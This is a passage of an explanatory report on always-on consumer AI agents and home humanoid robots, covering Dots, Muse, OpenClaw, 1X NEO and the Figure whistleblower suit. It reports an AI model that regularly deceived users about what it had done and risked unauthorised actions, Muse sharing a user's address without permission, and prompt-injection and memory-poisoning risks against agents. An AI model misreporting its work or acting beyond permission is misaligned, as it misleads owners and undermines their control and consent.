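OpenClaw's head start of more than two months doesn't fully explain its lead. At three months old, it had about 224,000 stars, eight times as many as NanoClaw at the same age. It also had the press coverage, the tutorials and by far the largest collection of skills, so latecomers faced much the same disadvantage as Windows' competitors in the 1990s.

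NanoClaw is more fairly compared with the other latecomers, Nanobot, ZeroClaw and PicoClaw. They started within two weeks of NanoClaw and mainly promised something other than security, yet they ended up with similar numbers of stars. This suggests that NanoClaw's late start limited its popularity far more than its caution did, and that security attracted few extra admirers. NanoClaw does lead the latecomers in copies, which people make when they want to change the code, so it may have had more committed users than its stars suggest.

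Pirch and colleagues found that IronClaw had the most stars of any security-focused variant in May 2026, but they don't say how many. They compared its protections with those of OpenClaw, Nanobot and NemoClaw, Nvidia's secure wrapper for OpenClaw. IronClaw restricted tools and network access more than OpenClaw did, and NemoClaw restricted them even more. But all four agents mixed trusted and untrusted text in the same context, so even people who chose a safer agent couldn't get full protection against the problem that Wang and colleagues measured.

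### Enthusiasts and ordinary consumers

Steinberger warned that "most non-techies should not install this", and the installation screen also displayed warnings. People who installed OpenClaw anyway were probably more technically skilled than the average smart speaker buyer, more patient with failures, and more interested in the agent for its own sake. Their enthusiasm is therefore weak evidence that a typical household wants an always-on agent, just as the rush to buy the first Aibos poorly predicted demand for robot dogs.

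Not all the users were experts, though. Cruz blames some of the exposed control pages on people who clicked through the setup or followed online influencers who recommended renting a server. Vincent Koc, one of the project's maintainers, told GitHub that many of the accepted first-time contributions came from people who weren't developers. They had a problem, got an agent to write a solution, and worked with the maintainers to finish it. This is a direct form of demand pull, because users were adding the features they wanted instead of waiting for a company to add them.

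Enthusiasts probably use OpenClaw more safely than most consumers would. They had read more warnings than most consumers ever will, yet tens of thousands of them still left a control page open to the internet. *Agents Unleashed* reports that many people ran OpenClaw on a separate computer to keep it away from their private data, although this doesn't protect an email account that the agent can use. Few ordinary households would go to that trouble and expense, so they depend much more on a product's default settings.

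Enthusiasts can also influence what companies offer everyone else. During the Super Bowl in February 2026, AI.com advertised what it called a secure version of OpenClaw that needed no technical skills, though Willison suspected it had no working product. OpenAI hired Steinberger the same month. By the autumn, OpenAI and Meta had their own always-on agents, Dots and Muse, for people who had never used a command line.

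## Meta's Muse and OpenAI's Dots, autumn 2026

Meta released a personal agent called Muse in the United States on 8 September 2026, and OpenAI launched Dots on 29 September. Both keep working while their owners are away, as OpenClaw does. But each runs on a cloud computer that the company provides, so owners don't have to set one up or leave a Mac Mini on overnight. Riley (2026) reports in *OpenAI launches Dots, always-on AI agents in ChatGPT* that most uses of Muse are free and that Meta sells subscriptions to heavier users. Dots come with a paid ChatGPT subscription.

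Smaller developers had released similar agents before Meta and OpenAI did. Instinct, a startup's personal agent that people use by messaging it, was already popular in Silicon Valley, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Unveils Dots, a Paid Work-Focused AI Agent, at Dev Day* (2026), a summary of an article by the technology journalist Casey Newton.

### Prices and uptake

According to CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026), Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said on 21 October that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up Muse accounts in a month and a half. That is over three times the highest figure for OpenClaw's monthly users, which suggests that interest in always-on agents extends well beyond hobbyists. But setting up an account is free, and ChatGPT Agent lost most of its weekly users within months of its launch. The number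 of people still giving Muse work after three months would be much better evidence of demand.

Dots started with a smaller audience. People with personal accounts needed ChatGPT Pro, which starts at $100 a month (Keverenge, 2026, *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide*). OpenAI tried Dots with some subscribers to Plus, which costs $20 a month (Bonifacic, 2026, *OpenAI brings its Dots personal agents to users*), in November and opened them to Plus subscribers generally on 2 December. Browser agents had spread the same way in 2025, from the most expensive plans to cheaper ones.

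OpenAI planned for businesses to use Dots from the start. According to its help page *Getting started with your dot*, dots became available by default to eligible company workspaces from 18 November unless an administrator opted out. The analyst Benedict Evans, quoted by Newsroom America, called the messages in OpenAI's launch video "rather confused" because they mixed software engineering with wedding planning. It is therefore hard to tell whether OpenAI built Dots for households or offices, whereas Muse is more clearly a consumer product.

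### What a dot does on its own

OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* gives the example of a television that the owner bought a few weeks ago. Together with the safeguards that Riley describes, the job would go roughly like this:

1. When nobody has given the dot any work, it looks for ways to help and notices that the television now costs $300 less. Its connections to the owner's apps are read-only during this research, so it can't send messages or change anything.
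2. It checks whether the shop matches lower prices.
3. It asks the owner, and starts a refund request only after the owner approves. Any action that could affect the owner's accounts or share information must also pass a separate automatic check, called auto-review.
4. A monitoring system can pause or stop the dot if it detects a safety concern.

The dot operates at roughly L4 on the scale by Feng and colleagues, where an agent works alone until it reaches a consequential action. Its background research is closer to L5, but it can do little damage while researching. When OpenClaw ran at night, it had no such limit and could use any permissions its owner had granted.

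Newton's dot drafted emails, answered a bookkeeper's questions and helped complete an insurance document. He estimated that it did about two hours of work and took 15 minutes of his time. One short trial by a journalist isn't much evidence, but it explains why people might accept an agent that reads their email.

A read-only connection should stop a malicious email from making a dot reply to it overnight, but it wouldn't necessarily stop the dot from remembering something false, as OpenClaw agents did when Zhang and colleagues let them read misleading posts. A dot's owner also has less control over its memory than OpenClaw's owners, who could open the memory file and delete a line. Xcelcor's *ChatGPT dots can now sign in to websites for you* (2026) quotes OpenAI's statement that users "currently cannot view, delete, or directly modify individual dot memories".

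### Which protections are on by default

OpenAI described its safeguards on launch day in *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026). They include a protected workspace for each dot, Custom Rules that the owner can write, and the separate check before a dot acts.

| Protection | Who sets it | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Separate cloud computer | Built in | The owner can also let the dot work on their laptop |
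| Read-only background research | Built in | The dot can still read false or malicious text |
| Auto-review | Built in | Harmful actions that the check misses |
| Approval of purchases | Built in | Owners who approve without reading |
| No password changes or money transfers | Built in, so the owner has to do these | Other actions on a site where the dot is signed in |
| Permission to open new websites | Apparently on by default | The owner can choose "Always allow", against OpenAI's advice |
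| Approval of emails | Apparently on by default | The owner can turn it off |
| Custom Rules | The owner | Owners who write none |

Most of the stronger protections don't depend on the owner. This clearly improves on Alexa's purchase code, which was off by default, and OpenClaw's sandbox, which still is. Custom Rules will probably be less useful, because the people who most need them are the least likely to write them. Tom's Guide's *7 rules you should give your ChatGPT Dot before letting it loose* recommends giving a dot instructions before it starts work, and distinguishes finding a cheaper internet provider from signing the owner up.

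When OpenAI expanded Dots to new customers on 2 December, it also let dots sign in to websites with saved passwords if the owner approves. For logins stored in the password manager 1Password, OpenAI says the model never sees the password. *Hands-On with ChatGPT Work's New Cloud Browser Feature* (Voorhees, 2026) describes a similar protection that OpenAI had built for ChatGPT Work a month before Dots existed. A dot stays signed in until the session expires, so one approval can cover many visits, but the dot still has to ask before it pays for or books anything.

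OpenAI also admits that its defences against prompt injection reduce the risk without eliminating it. In June it introduced Lockdown Mode, which adds protection against these attacks. *OpenAI rolls out a Lockdown Mode for extra protection* (Bonifacic, 2026) describes the mode as meant for the small set of users who might need it. That set is probably growing, because a $20 subscriber can now have an agent that reads emails from strangers and acts on the subscriber's accounts.

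### What outsiders have checked

Britain's privacy regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), reminded OpenAI of its legal duties before Dots reached British users. OpenAI then agreed to voluntary monitoring, as Meta had done for Muse eight days earlier. KBY Technologies' *ICO Says OpenAI Agreed to Voluntary Monitoring of Dots* (2026) points out that the monitoring is neither an approval nor a test. In its statements, the ICO doesn't specify what the companies must report or how often, and it hasn't said that it examined Dots and found them compliant.

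On 16 November, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that four outside organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, would evaluate its safeguards, its monitoring systems and its models' alignment, meaning how well their behaviour matches what people intend. This deeper inspection could eventually show how often auto-review misses something dangerous, but it started seven weeks after Dots went on sale and covers OpenAI's systems in general.

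The order resembles that of earlier products, except that OpenAI released the protections together with the agent. Outside evidence on whether they work comes later, so customers have to take them on trust.

### Muse's early mistakes

Muse also has a dedicated cloud computer, and SiliconANGLE's headline at its launch called it "secure-by-design". TechSpot's *OpenAI takes on Meta Muse with always-on Dots agents* (2026) reports that in its first weeks, Muse gave a user's home address to someone on Facebook Marketplace without permission and invited them over. A dedicated computer can't prevent this kind of failure, because the agent was using information it legitimately had. The protection for this is to check what the agent tells other people, either by asking the owner or by having a second system review the message.

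Meta had also run an internal experiment in which human contractors handled some of Muse's calls. One contractor made a racist remark during a call. Meta ended the experiment after its own employees objected on privacy grounds. Facebook had used people in the same way for its assistant M a decade earlier.

Amazon blocked Muse from shopping on its site, arguing that the agent didn't identify itself properly. TechSpot reports that Amazon was also working to block agents from Google and OpenAI. Identification would help shops tell a customer's agent from a malicious program. But Amazon has its own shopping assistant, so it would benefit from keeping rival agents out even if they identified themselves properly.

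These incidents don't show that Muse is less safe than Dots. Muse had a three-week head start and is free, so it probably had far more users to run into problems. A fair comparison would need the number of serious mistakes per thousand tasks from both companies.

### The model OpenAI held back

On 28 September, the day before it launched Dots, OpenAI announced that it was holding back its newest model, GPT-6.1 Astra. TechSpot calls this a delay, while Newsroom America says the company scrapped the model. Among other faults, GPT-6.1 Astra regularly deceived users about what it had and hadn't done. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had become more persistent at completing tasks, and that the company had to balance this against the risk of unauthorised actions. Dots launched on the older GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI considers much better aligned.

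This is good evidence against the claim that safety always comes last. Buyers would notice that a more determined agent finishes more jobs, but OpenAI gave up that advantage before releasing the model, while Muse was getting a lot of attention. By contrast, OpenAI had released the flattering version of GPT-4o despite its testers' doubts and withdrawn it four days later.

TechSpot questioned the timing of OpenAI's launch, because the company was asking people to trust an agent with their accounts less than 24 hours after admitting that a newer model had behaved badly. Newsroom America described the decision as part of a "seemingly never-ending series of disclosures" about agents misbehaving in OpenAI's tests. The frequent disclosures may mean that OpenAI's agents misbehave often, or that OpenAI tests more carefully and publishes more of what it finds.

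A stronger objection is that OpenAI had commercial reasons to hold the model back. An agent that says it has sent an invoice when it hasn't will soon annoy its owner, so fixing this is partly ordinary quality control. Unauthorised actions are a better test of OpenAI's motives, since some of them would please the owner until one went wrong.

The decision also set OpenAI back less than it might seem, because it had another very capable model, only weeks old, and Dots still launched the next day. That older model, Astra, was not an especially cautious choice either. In *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, OpenAI rated it as the company's first model with "Critical" cybersecurity capability. With the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without step-by-step human guidance. OpenAI concluded that this required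 stronger safeguards and released the model with them.

OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* on the day it held back GPT-6.1 Astra. The document argues that companies should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue training their most advanced models with reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. OpenAI says it is still working towards a full safety case of the kind used in aviation. Holding back the model shows that OpenAI will sometimes put safety before a better product, at least when it has a good alternative to sell.

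### Who pays for a mistaken purchase

The two companies also have different reasons to have their products ask users before buying something. Zuckerberg has said Meta plans to fund Muse by taking a share of transactions, while OpenAI sells subscriptions to Dots.

Suppose people ask a free agent to make 100 purchases of $50 each, and the company takes a 2 percent fee. It earns $100. If it adds a confirmation step and 20 purchases fall through because people get distracted or change their minds, it earns $80.

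Now suppose one purchase in 100 is a mistake that the confirmation step would catch. If the company must refund that purchase, skipping the step leaves it with $50, so it should ask for confirmation. If the user bears the loss, the company keeps $100 and makes more money by skipping the step.

More generally, let *f* be the fee rate, *s* the share of purchases that the step loses, *e* the share that are mistakes, and *r* the share of each mistaken purchase that the company must refund. If the step catches every mistake, skipping it is more profitable when

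*s* × *f* > *r* × *e*

In the example, *s* × *f* is 0.2 × 0.02, or 0.004. If one purchase in 100 is a mistake, the company will want the step only if it has to cover more than 40 percent of the loss. If it has to cover all of the loss, it will want the step when more than one purchase in 250 is a mistake. The price of the goods doesn't affect the result because the fee and the refund both rise in proportion to it.

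In practice, confirmation steps miss many mistakes. In Anthropic's figures for Claude Code, testers refused 13.6 percent of dangerous commands, while an automatic check blocked 89 percent. Coding differs from shopping, but the gap shows how much the quality of the safeguard matters.

| What the company does | Earnings if it refunds mistakes | Earnings if the user bears them |
|---|---|---|
| Skips the step | $50 | $100 |
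| Asks, and users catch every mistake | $80 | $80 |
| Asks, and users catch 13.6% | About $37 | About $80 |
| Uses an automatic check that catches 89% | About $94 | About $99 |

Liability alone doesn't make a company keep a confirmation step that users click through, because the step costs more in lost sales than it saves in refunds. But liability does give the company a strong reason to build a better check. The automatic check performs best in this example partly because the example assumes it never blocks a good purchase. If the user bears the loss, even this check earns the company slightly less than doing nothing.

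A Plus subscriber pays OpenAI $20 a month whether or not the dot buys anything, so OpenAI loses no money directly when the dot's questions lead someone to abandon a purchase. It loses money only if the questions become so tiresome that people cancel. Each cancellation costs it $20 a month, as much as the fee-funded company loses from 20 abandoned purchases.

OpenAI's rules fit this reasoning. The company requires approval for every purchase. In November it introduced ChatGPT Wallet. *You can now tempt fate and give your banking information to ChatGPT* (Bonk, 2026) describes Wallet as a way for OpenAI's agents to buy things on a user's behalf. OpenAI says Wallet keeps card details from both the dot and the shop. But one company's behaviour can't confirm a theory about business models, especially since ChatGPT Agent already asked before purchases in 2025.

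The difference could also shrink. Meta sells some subscriptions, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told reporters to expect a mass-market product "for billions of people someday", which would be hard to fund with $20 subscriptions alone. Meta also has reasons beyond refunds to avoid bad purchases, because a user who stops trusting Muse takes all their future transactions elsewhere. Judging from this example, trouble is likely mainly where users pay for mistakes that are small or hard to notice.

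### What brought the safeguards forward

OpenClaw's failures plausibly influenced Dots. They became public between January and March 2026, and OpenAI hired OpenClaw's creator in February. Dots' separate computer and read-only background research address two of OpenClaw's weaknesses fairly directly. But ChatGPT Agent already worked on a virtual computer and asked before buying things in July 2025, months before OpenClaw existed. OpenAI probably took much of the design from its own earlier products, and OpenClaw showed what could go wrong when an agent worked overnight with too much power.

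Lawsuits over chatbot harm probably influenced who may use Dots more than how they work. Before the launch, families and the state of Florida had sued OpenAI over harm to young people, which may explain why it restricts Dots to adults. The connection between those suits and auto-review or purchase approvals is less obvious. Eight more states sued two weeks after the launch, too late to have shaped the first version.

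Privacy law seems to have had some effect in Europe. The ICO spoke to OpenAI before the British release, and OpenAI introduced a Privacy Center for Dots on 2 December, the day it extended them to Britain, Switzerland and the European Economic Area. But OpenAI was also preparing for many more customers and might have built the Privacy Center anyway.

Prospective buyers may have influenced the safeguards. People won't connect their email and bank accounts to an agent they expect to misuse them, and Newton argues that the company that manages the downsides best will have a big business. OpenAI evidently thinks this matters to customers, since its announcement, *Introducing dots*, has a section called "You're always in control". Ford had also advertised safety, but a dot's owner has to hand over private information before the product is much use, so distrust is a bigger obstacle for OpenAI than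 it was for Ford.

Buyers' expectations probably encouraged both companies to promise safety but put less pressure on them to prove it. Muse's privacy problems were public by the end of September, and three weeks later Meta announced that Muse had 10 million accounts. More people might have joined without the bad publicity, and many probably never heard about it, but the problems clearly didn't stop millions of people from trying a free agent.

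The White House accord came too late to explain the first safeguards. *What's In A Name?* (Arnold & Porter, 2026) describes it as a set of voluntary commitments that companies signed with President Trump on 29 September, three weeks after Muse's release and the same day OpenAI launched Dots. The companies may have anticipated some of its terms, but they had clearly designed the agents by then. The accord is only beginning to have practical effects. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, 2026) reports that Meta, OpenAI and four other companies agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, with minimum standards for internal controls due a month later.

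## Humanoid robots for the home, 2025 to 2026

A home robot with arms can injure its owner, whereas an always-on software agent can at worst waste their money or leak their secrets. On 28 October 2025 the company 1X, founded in Norway and now manufacturing in California, began taking orders for NEO, a humanoid robot about 168 centimetres tall designed for housework. *For $20,000, a humanoid robot will do your household chores for you* (Merritt, 2025) gives the price as $20,000, or $499 a month with a six-month commitment. The monthly payments would equal the purchase price after about 40 months.

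### Plans and deliveries

Three other companies have prominent humanoids that households might one day buy, and one of them already sells to the public. The last column of this table relies mainly on *What is a humanoid robot?* (2026), a guide that the trade site Modern Robotics & A.I. updated on 30 November.

| Robot | Plan | Price | Position at the end of November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1X NEO | First American homes in 2026, capacity for over 100,000 robots a year by the end of 2027 | $20,000 or $499 a month | Taking orders, no confirmed delivery to a customer |
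| Figure 03 | Household chores as well as factory work | Not published | Business partners only |
| Tesla Optimus | Public sales possible by the end of 2027 | As low as $20,000, according to Elon Musk | Not on sale |
| Unitree R1 and G1 | Low-priced humanoids for any buyer | From $4,900 and $13,500 | On sale online |

The commercial release date for Tesla's Optimus robot has already slipped. *Engineer says he was fired* (Ngo, 2025) reported that Musk said Optimus would be ready in late 2025 or 2026. By October 2026, Musk was talking about the end of 2027, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of an article in *MIT Technology Review*.

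A household can order a Unitree humanoid, but it will get more entertainment than housework out of one. Modern Robotics & A.I. cites an estimate that companies shipped 16,500 humanoids worldwide in the third quarter of 2026, about 4,400 of them Unitree's, and that most went to factories, laboratories and schools or universities. Nexithon Technologies' *The Humanoid Deployment Ledger* (2026) cites an estimate by Alex Zhou, founder of the robotics company LinkerBot, that of some 20,000 humanoids installed in 2025, only a few thousand at most do any work, and that people bought most of the rest for entertainment.

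Reports conflict on whether the humanoid robot NEO is already on sale. In October 2026, the Russian technology magazine Компьютерра reported in *Гуманоиды наконец-то пришли в квартиры, но с одним неловким нюансом* ("Humanoids have finally arrived in flats, but with one awkward catch") that NEO is on sale but works under an operator in a virtual reality headset. Nine days later, Koetsier (2026), in *Your Humanoid Robot Might Also Be Your Smart Home Hub*, called NEO "upcoming".

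Much of the confusion probably comes from treating sales, production and delivery as the same thing. 1X's *NEO Factory* (2026), published on 30 April, says that full-scale production had begun but that the first robots were going to employees, who would test them at home. NEO has therefore been in some homes for months. The trade press could have missed a delivery to a customer, but 1X has good reason to publicise its first one. The company had until 31 December to keep its promise.

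### Ten thousand deposits

1X says it sold out a year's production, 10,000 robots, in five days. Robotics 24/7's *1X announces NEO consumer-ready humanoid robot pre-order details, with $200 deposit* shows that customers could reserve a robot for 1 percent of its price. The 10,000 deposits come to $2 million, compared with $200 million if every customer bought the robot, so they are weaker evidence of demand than completed sales would be. Orders for the Rabbit R1 had come in even faster, before reviewers could try it.

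The orders still influence what 1X builds. The company says it took them partly to find out who wants a NEO and where they live, and that it has since talked to dozens of early customers about which features to include. 1X is therefore iterating on the product before anyone has used it. The feature fatigue studies suggest that such customers will ask for more functions than they later want, and they can't yet report problems they would find by using the robot, such as it blocking the hallway.

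1X also has prospective customers outside the home. In December 2025 it agreed to make as many as 10,000 robots available by 2030 to companies owned by the investment firm EQT, mainly for factories, warehouses and similar workplaces.

### What NEO does alone

According to The Robot Report, 1X promised that from the first day NEO would open the door to guests, fetch things and turn off the lights at night. eWeek's *1X Opens US Factory, Targets 10,000 Humanoid Robots in First Year* also lists reminders and a memory of earlier conversations, which chatbots already had. It describes folding laundry, the chore in most of the publicity, as something NEO may eventually help with.

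When NEO doesn't know how to do a chore, its owner can book a 1X employee to do it by teleoperation. This arrangement fits poorly on Feng and colleagues' scale, which has no place for a third person. A NEO emptying the dishwasher looks like L5 to an owner reading on the sofa, but the AI has hardly any autonomy if an operator is moving the robot's arms.

Joanna Stern of the *Wall Street Journal* tried NEO before the launch, and an operator controlled it for every chore she saw. Putting three items in a dishwasher took five minutes. The robot has improved since then. *Home robots can already walk* (Vargas, 2026) describes new hands that sense touch and control their grip, but concludes that NEO still needs reliable autonomy before it can handle everyday chores. In a Polish article from the same week, *Nagrali wideo o rękach robota. Twórcy 1X NEO mieli dobry powód*, Mielnik (2026) also expects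 operators to steer it at first.

1X's factory announcement attributes to its chief executive, Bernt Børnich, the view that humanoids are a manufacturing problem rather than a robotics problem. Many researchers disagree. *Media Monitor* quotes the AI scientist Yann LeCun as saying that none of the companies building humanoids knows how to make them smart enough to be useful.

### How a chore becomes training data

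Teleoperation gets the dishes done, and it also produces the examples from which a robot can learn to do them. The usual method has five steps:

1. The operator sees through the robot's cameras and moves a pair of controllers, and the robot's arms follow.
2. Many times a second, the software records what the robot sensed and what the operator did. At ten records a second, a 20-minute job produces 12,000 examples.
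3. Engineers train a model to predict the operator's movement from the robot's sensor readings.
4. The model tries the chore itself, and an operator takes over when it gets stuck.
5. The company adds the takeovers to the training data, retrains the model and sends it to every robot.

Step 3 is ordinary curve fitting on a huge scale. If *o* is what the robot sensed, *a* is the operator's movement and π(*o*) is the movement the model would have chosen, training adjusts the model to make this average over *n* examples as small as possible:

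Error = (1/*n*) × Σ |π(*o*) − *a*|²

The takeovers in step 4 are especially valuable for training. A skilled operator rarely drops a plate, so a model trained only on skilled work has few examples of what to do when a plate is slipping. Sacra's *1X Teleoperated Home Robot Service* describes operators across the industry both preventing failures in unfamiliar situations and supplying labelled examples for retraining.

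Contrary Research explains that 1X chose consumers over factories because it believes homes are the best place to train a general-purpose robot. If 10,000 owners each booked one hour a week, 1X would collect 520,000 hours of demonstrations in a year, from thousands of different homes. Early customers would pay for the robots that recorded them, and later customers would benefit. Børnich described this to Stern as a "social contract", because the company can't improve the product without its customers' data.

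The cost of labour gives 1X a further reason to automate. Suppose an operator costs $25 an hour. A customer who rents a NEO for $499 a month and books one hour of operator time a week uses about $108 of labour a month. At five hours a week, the labour costs $542, more than the rent. Facebook's assistant M had the same problem. NEO owners might not mind if an operator controls the robot, as long as the housework gets done, but 1X can't sell cheap housework for long unless the robot does most of it alone.

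It is unclear whether more demonstrations will be enough. According to *Media Monitor*, today's best systems can do complicated things they have practised but are likely to fail at anything outside their training. Jonathan Hurst of the robot maker Agility Robotics says the idea that more data will fix this is fundamentally flawed. But a model from the start-up Physical Intelligence nearly managed to load a sweet potato into an air fryer without having trained on that task.

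Companies can also collect data without steering a robot around a customer's home. In January 2026, 1X (2026) announced a model that learns from internet video and then from a smaller amount of robot data. The company says this lets NEO attempt tasks with objects the robot has never encountered. Sunday Robotics, a competitor, has had people do their own chores while wearing gloves that record their hand movements. If these methods work, customers will have to supply fewer demonstrations.

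### An operator in the living room

An operator who helps the robot with chores may also see or hear private things, such as medicine on the counter or an argument in the next room. The Robot Report lists two protections: no-go zones that the robot won't enter and software that can blur people's faces. Owners also choose when to schedule a session. 1X announced these sensible protections along with the robot, but blurring faces doesn't hide other private information, such as a letter from the bank. iRobot's testers had also agreed to be recorded, and their photographs later leaked.

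NEO's buyers know about the operator, unlike Alexa's early owners, who didn't know that staff listened to them. Coverage of the launch featured the arrangement prominently, and 1X still reports 10,000 orders in the first five days. Either these buyers accepted the loss of privacy, or they expected to avoid it by never booking a session.

Having a person in control also improves safety, because people recognise a toddler crawling under the table, or a pan that has just come off the stove, far more reliably than a robot in an unfamiliar kitchen. But an operator can't prevent every collision. If video and commands take a quarter of a second to travel, an arm moving at one metre per second covers 25 centimetres before the operator's reaction can reach it. The robot therefore has to handle sudden contact by itself, and 1X says NEO runs its safety-critical functions on its onboard computer.

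Sacra expects operators to move from doing chores to handling only unusual cases. That would give owners more privacy but also remove much of the attention that made teleoperation safer. One person supervising ten mostly competent robots would be in a similar position to the Claude Code testers, who refused fewer dangerous commands as a session went on.

Attackers can also gain remote control of a robot. In September 2025, IEEE Spectrum reported that two security researchers had found a flaw in the Bluetooth setup of several Unitree robots, including the G1. Someone nearby could take over a robot, and the infected robot could then spread the attack to other robots within range. A hijacked humanoid could do more than the vacuum cleaners in the Ecovacs cases, which intruders could only drive around and shout through.

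### Weight, speed and contact force

NEO weighs about 30 kilograms, less than half as much as many adults. *1X NEO Review (2026)* (Mchunu, 2026) lists a soft polymer lattice under NEO's washable cover. The robot's motors move its joints by pulling braided cords, which 1X calls tendons. The company says this makes the movement safe, quiet and efficient.

A short calculation shows why these choices matter. Treat a collision as a moving mass *m* hitting a spring of stiffness *k* at speed *v*, with the person's body pinned against something so that it can't move away. The spring compresses by a distance *x* until it has absorbed all the energy:

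½*mv*² = ½*kx*²

The peak force is *F* = *kx*, so

*F* = *v* × √(*mk*)

Halving the speed halves the force. Halving the mass reduces it by only about 30 percent. Padding reduces *k*, often by a lot, because two springs in a row are softer than either one. Here is an invented example using 150,000 newtons per metre, a figure engineers use for the forehead, and padding of 10,000:

| Arm | Moving mass | Speed | Peak force |
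|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 4 kg | 1 m/s | 775 newtons |
| Hard, lighter | 2 kg | 1 m/s | 548 newtons |
| Padded, lighter | 2 kg | 1 m/s | 137 newtons |
| Padded, lighter, slower | 2 kg | 0.5 m/s | 68 newtons |

The padding in the third row has to compress by about 1.4 centimetres. If it's thinner than that, the hard part underneath reaches the person. The padding also doesn't protect the person from a kitchen knife in the robot's hand.

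A motor that drives a joint through gears resists being pushed backwards. This resistance grows with the square of the gear ratio, so 100-to-1 gearing makes the motor's inertia seem 10,000 times larger at the joint. Strong motors need less gearing, and tendons let designers put them closer to the body, so the arm is lighter if it hits someone.

Low weight matters most when the robot falls. A 30-kilogram robot whose centre of mass drops 84 centimetres releases about 250 joules, roughly 250 times the energy in the 2-kilogram arm moving at one metre per second. A robot twice as heavy would release twice as much. But high speed can undo this advantage. Mchunu reports that 1X's materials give a top running speed of 6.2 metres per second, at which NEO would carry nearly 20 times as much energy as at walking pace. Housework doesn't require that speed, so a software speed limit may protect people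 more than the lattice does.

A robot can also use a model of its own body to notice contact. It calculates how hard its motors should have to work to move the arm as planned. If they are working harder than that, the arm is probably touching something, and the robot can stop. This safety check uses much of the same information that the robot needs to move accurately.

These protections came before NEO's autonomy, the reverse of the order in most of the products so far. 1X could not have added them later through a software update. They also help sell the robot, even to buyers who know nothing about contact forces, because a light, soft machine is quieter, gets more out of its battery and looks less alarming in a living room. NEO can still lift about 70 kilograms, according to its maker, and a robot that strong can hurt someone even when it moves slowly.

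### The lawsuit against Figure

Robert Gruendel was the principal robotic safety engineer at Figure, a Californian humanoid robot company that turned towards the home market in 2025. In January that year, Figure announced a safety centre that he would lead. Bloomberg Law's *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks* (2025) reports that he sued the company on 21 November in federal court in the Northern District of California, claiming it had fired him for raising safety concerns.

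Landymore's *Whistleblower Says He Was Fired for Warning Execs* reports Gruendel's allegations about his former employer's Figure 02 robot. Gruendel says that in tests he measured impacts twenty times higher than the threshold of pain, and estimated the force at more than twice what it takes to fracture an adult's skull. He also says a malfunctioning robot narrowly missed an employee when it punched a refrigerator, leaving a gash a quarter of an inch deep in the steel door.

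Nobody has published independent measurements of the forces. They are physically plausible, since the formula above gives about 4,300 newtons for a hard 5-kilogram arm moving at 5 metres per second, and a few thousand newtons can break a skull. Figure 02 was mainly an industrial robot, and Figure gave Figure 03 foam padding and a textile cover, so buyers can't tell from the test results how hard the newer robot would hit them.

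According to Ngo, Gruendel's other main allegation is that Figure "gutted" a safety plan after its funding round closed in September. He says he had presented the plan to two prospective investors and that it helped persuade them to invest. The round valued the company at $39 billion, 15 times its value in early 2024. *‘Skull-Cracking Force’*, a blogger's longer account of the complaint, adds that executives allegedly blocked several protections because they would make the robot look less impressive to investors. The chief engineer allegedly had one safety feature removed because he disliked how it looked.

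Figure denies all this. It told CNBC that it had dismissed Gruendel for poor performance and would discredit his "falsehoods" in court. Gruendel says he had received a raise and a good review only weeks earlier, and that Figure told him it was dismissing him because of a change in business direction. In June he had publicly praised the company's "safety-forward approach", though he was writing about its battery and still worked there. There appears to have been no ruling or settlement by early December 2026, so Gruendel's allegations remain one side's claims.

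If the allegations are true, customers had little influence, because Figure wasn't selling to households. The alleged pressure came partly from investors, who seem to have wanted two conflicting things. They valued a detailed safety plan when deciding whether to invest, and the executives thought they would also value a robot that looked powerful in a demonstration. After investing, they could still watch the demonstrations, but checking the safety work was much harder, a difficulty similar to the one buyers of seat belts had in 1956.

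Investors are willing to fund humanoids long before customers buy them. Agility Robotics, which sells its robots to warehouses and factories, went public in November 2026 at a valuation of $2.5 billion. Its revenue for the first half of the year was $174,362, according to Nexithon Technologies.

### Robots that fall when the power goes off

The main international safety standard for household robots is ISO 13482, published in 2014. It covers personal care robots, including those that fetch and carry objects, support a person's movements, or carry riders. The standard requires manufacturers to identify hazards such as collisions, instability and battery fires, remove what they can by design, add protective functions for the others, and warn users about any remaining risks. By 2025 ISO was revising it to cover service robots more broadly.

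Factories have more detailed rules for robots that work beside people. DGUV's *Collaborative robot systems* (2017), from the German accident insurers' association, describes options including slowing the robot as a person approaches and limiting its power and force. Engineers treat a hand trapped against a table differently from a blow the body can recoil from, which COVR's *Test Gripper for Limiting Physical Interaction Energy* (2021) calls transient contact. The pain limits came from tests on adult volunteers, so they are of little use for judging what would hurt a two-year-old.

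Both sets of rules rely heavily on stopping the robot. *Robot Safety Standards & Functional Safety* sets out three ways to do it:

- cut the power at once and let the joints coast to a halt
- slow down under control, then cut the power
- stop and keep the power on to hold the position

A robot arm bolted to the floor, or a robot vacuum cleaner, is safe after any kind of emergency stop. A robot on two legs stays upright only by making constant small corrections, so if an emergency stop cuts the power, it falls, possibly onto the person who pressed the button. Keeping the power on prevents the fall but leaves a possibly faulty computer controlling the motors. A better response might be to kneel or sit down first, but this takes a second or two and needs a clear patch of floor.

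ISO has therefore started a separate standard, ISO 25785-1, for industrial robots with "actively controlled stability", which includes legged machines and some wheeled ones. It was still a working draft in 2025, and ISO standards typically take about three years, so a final version before 2027 would be faster than usual. It will apply to workplaces, not homes. A company can avoid much of the problem by giving its home robot a wide wheeled base, as Sunday Robotics has done.

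Robotics 24/7 describes ISO's robot safety standards as voluntary guidance, though a court or an insurer may ask why a company ignored them.

### Driverless cars need permission

Waymo's driverless cars are also heavy autonomous robots that move among people, but the company needs permits from the state of California, which limit where it can use them. On 11 November 2026 the state barred Waymo's cars from freeways, after several drove into a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars holding back traffic. Waymo says nobody was hurt and nothing was hit. It then paused driverless freeway rides across the country.

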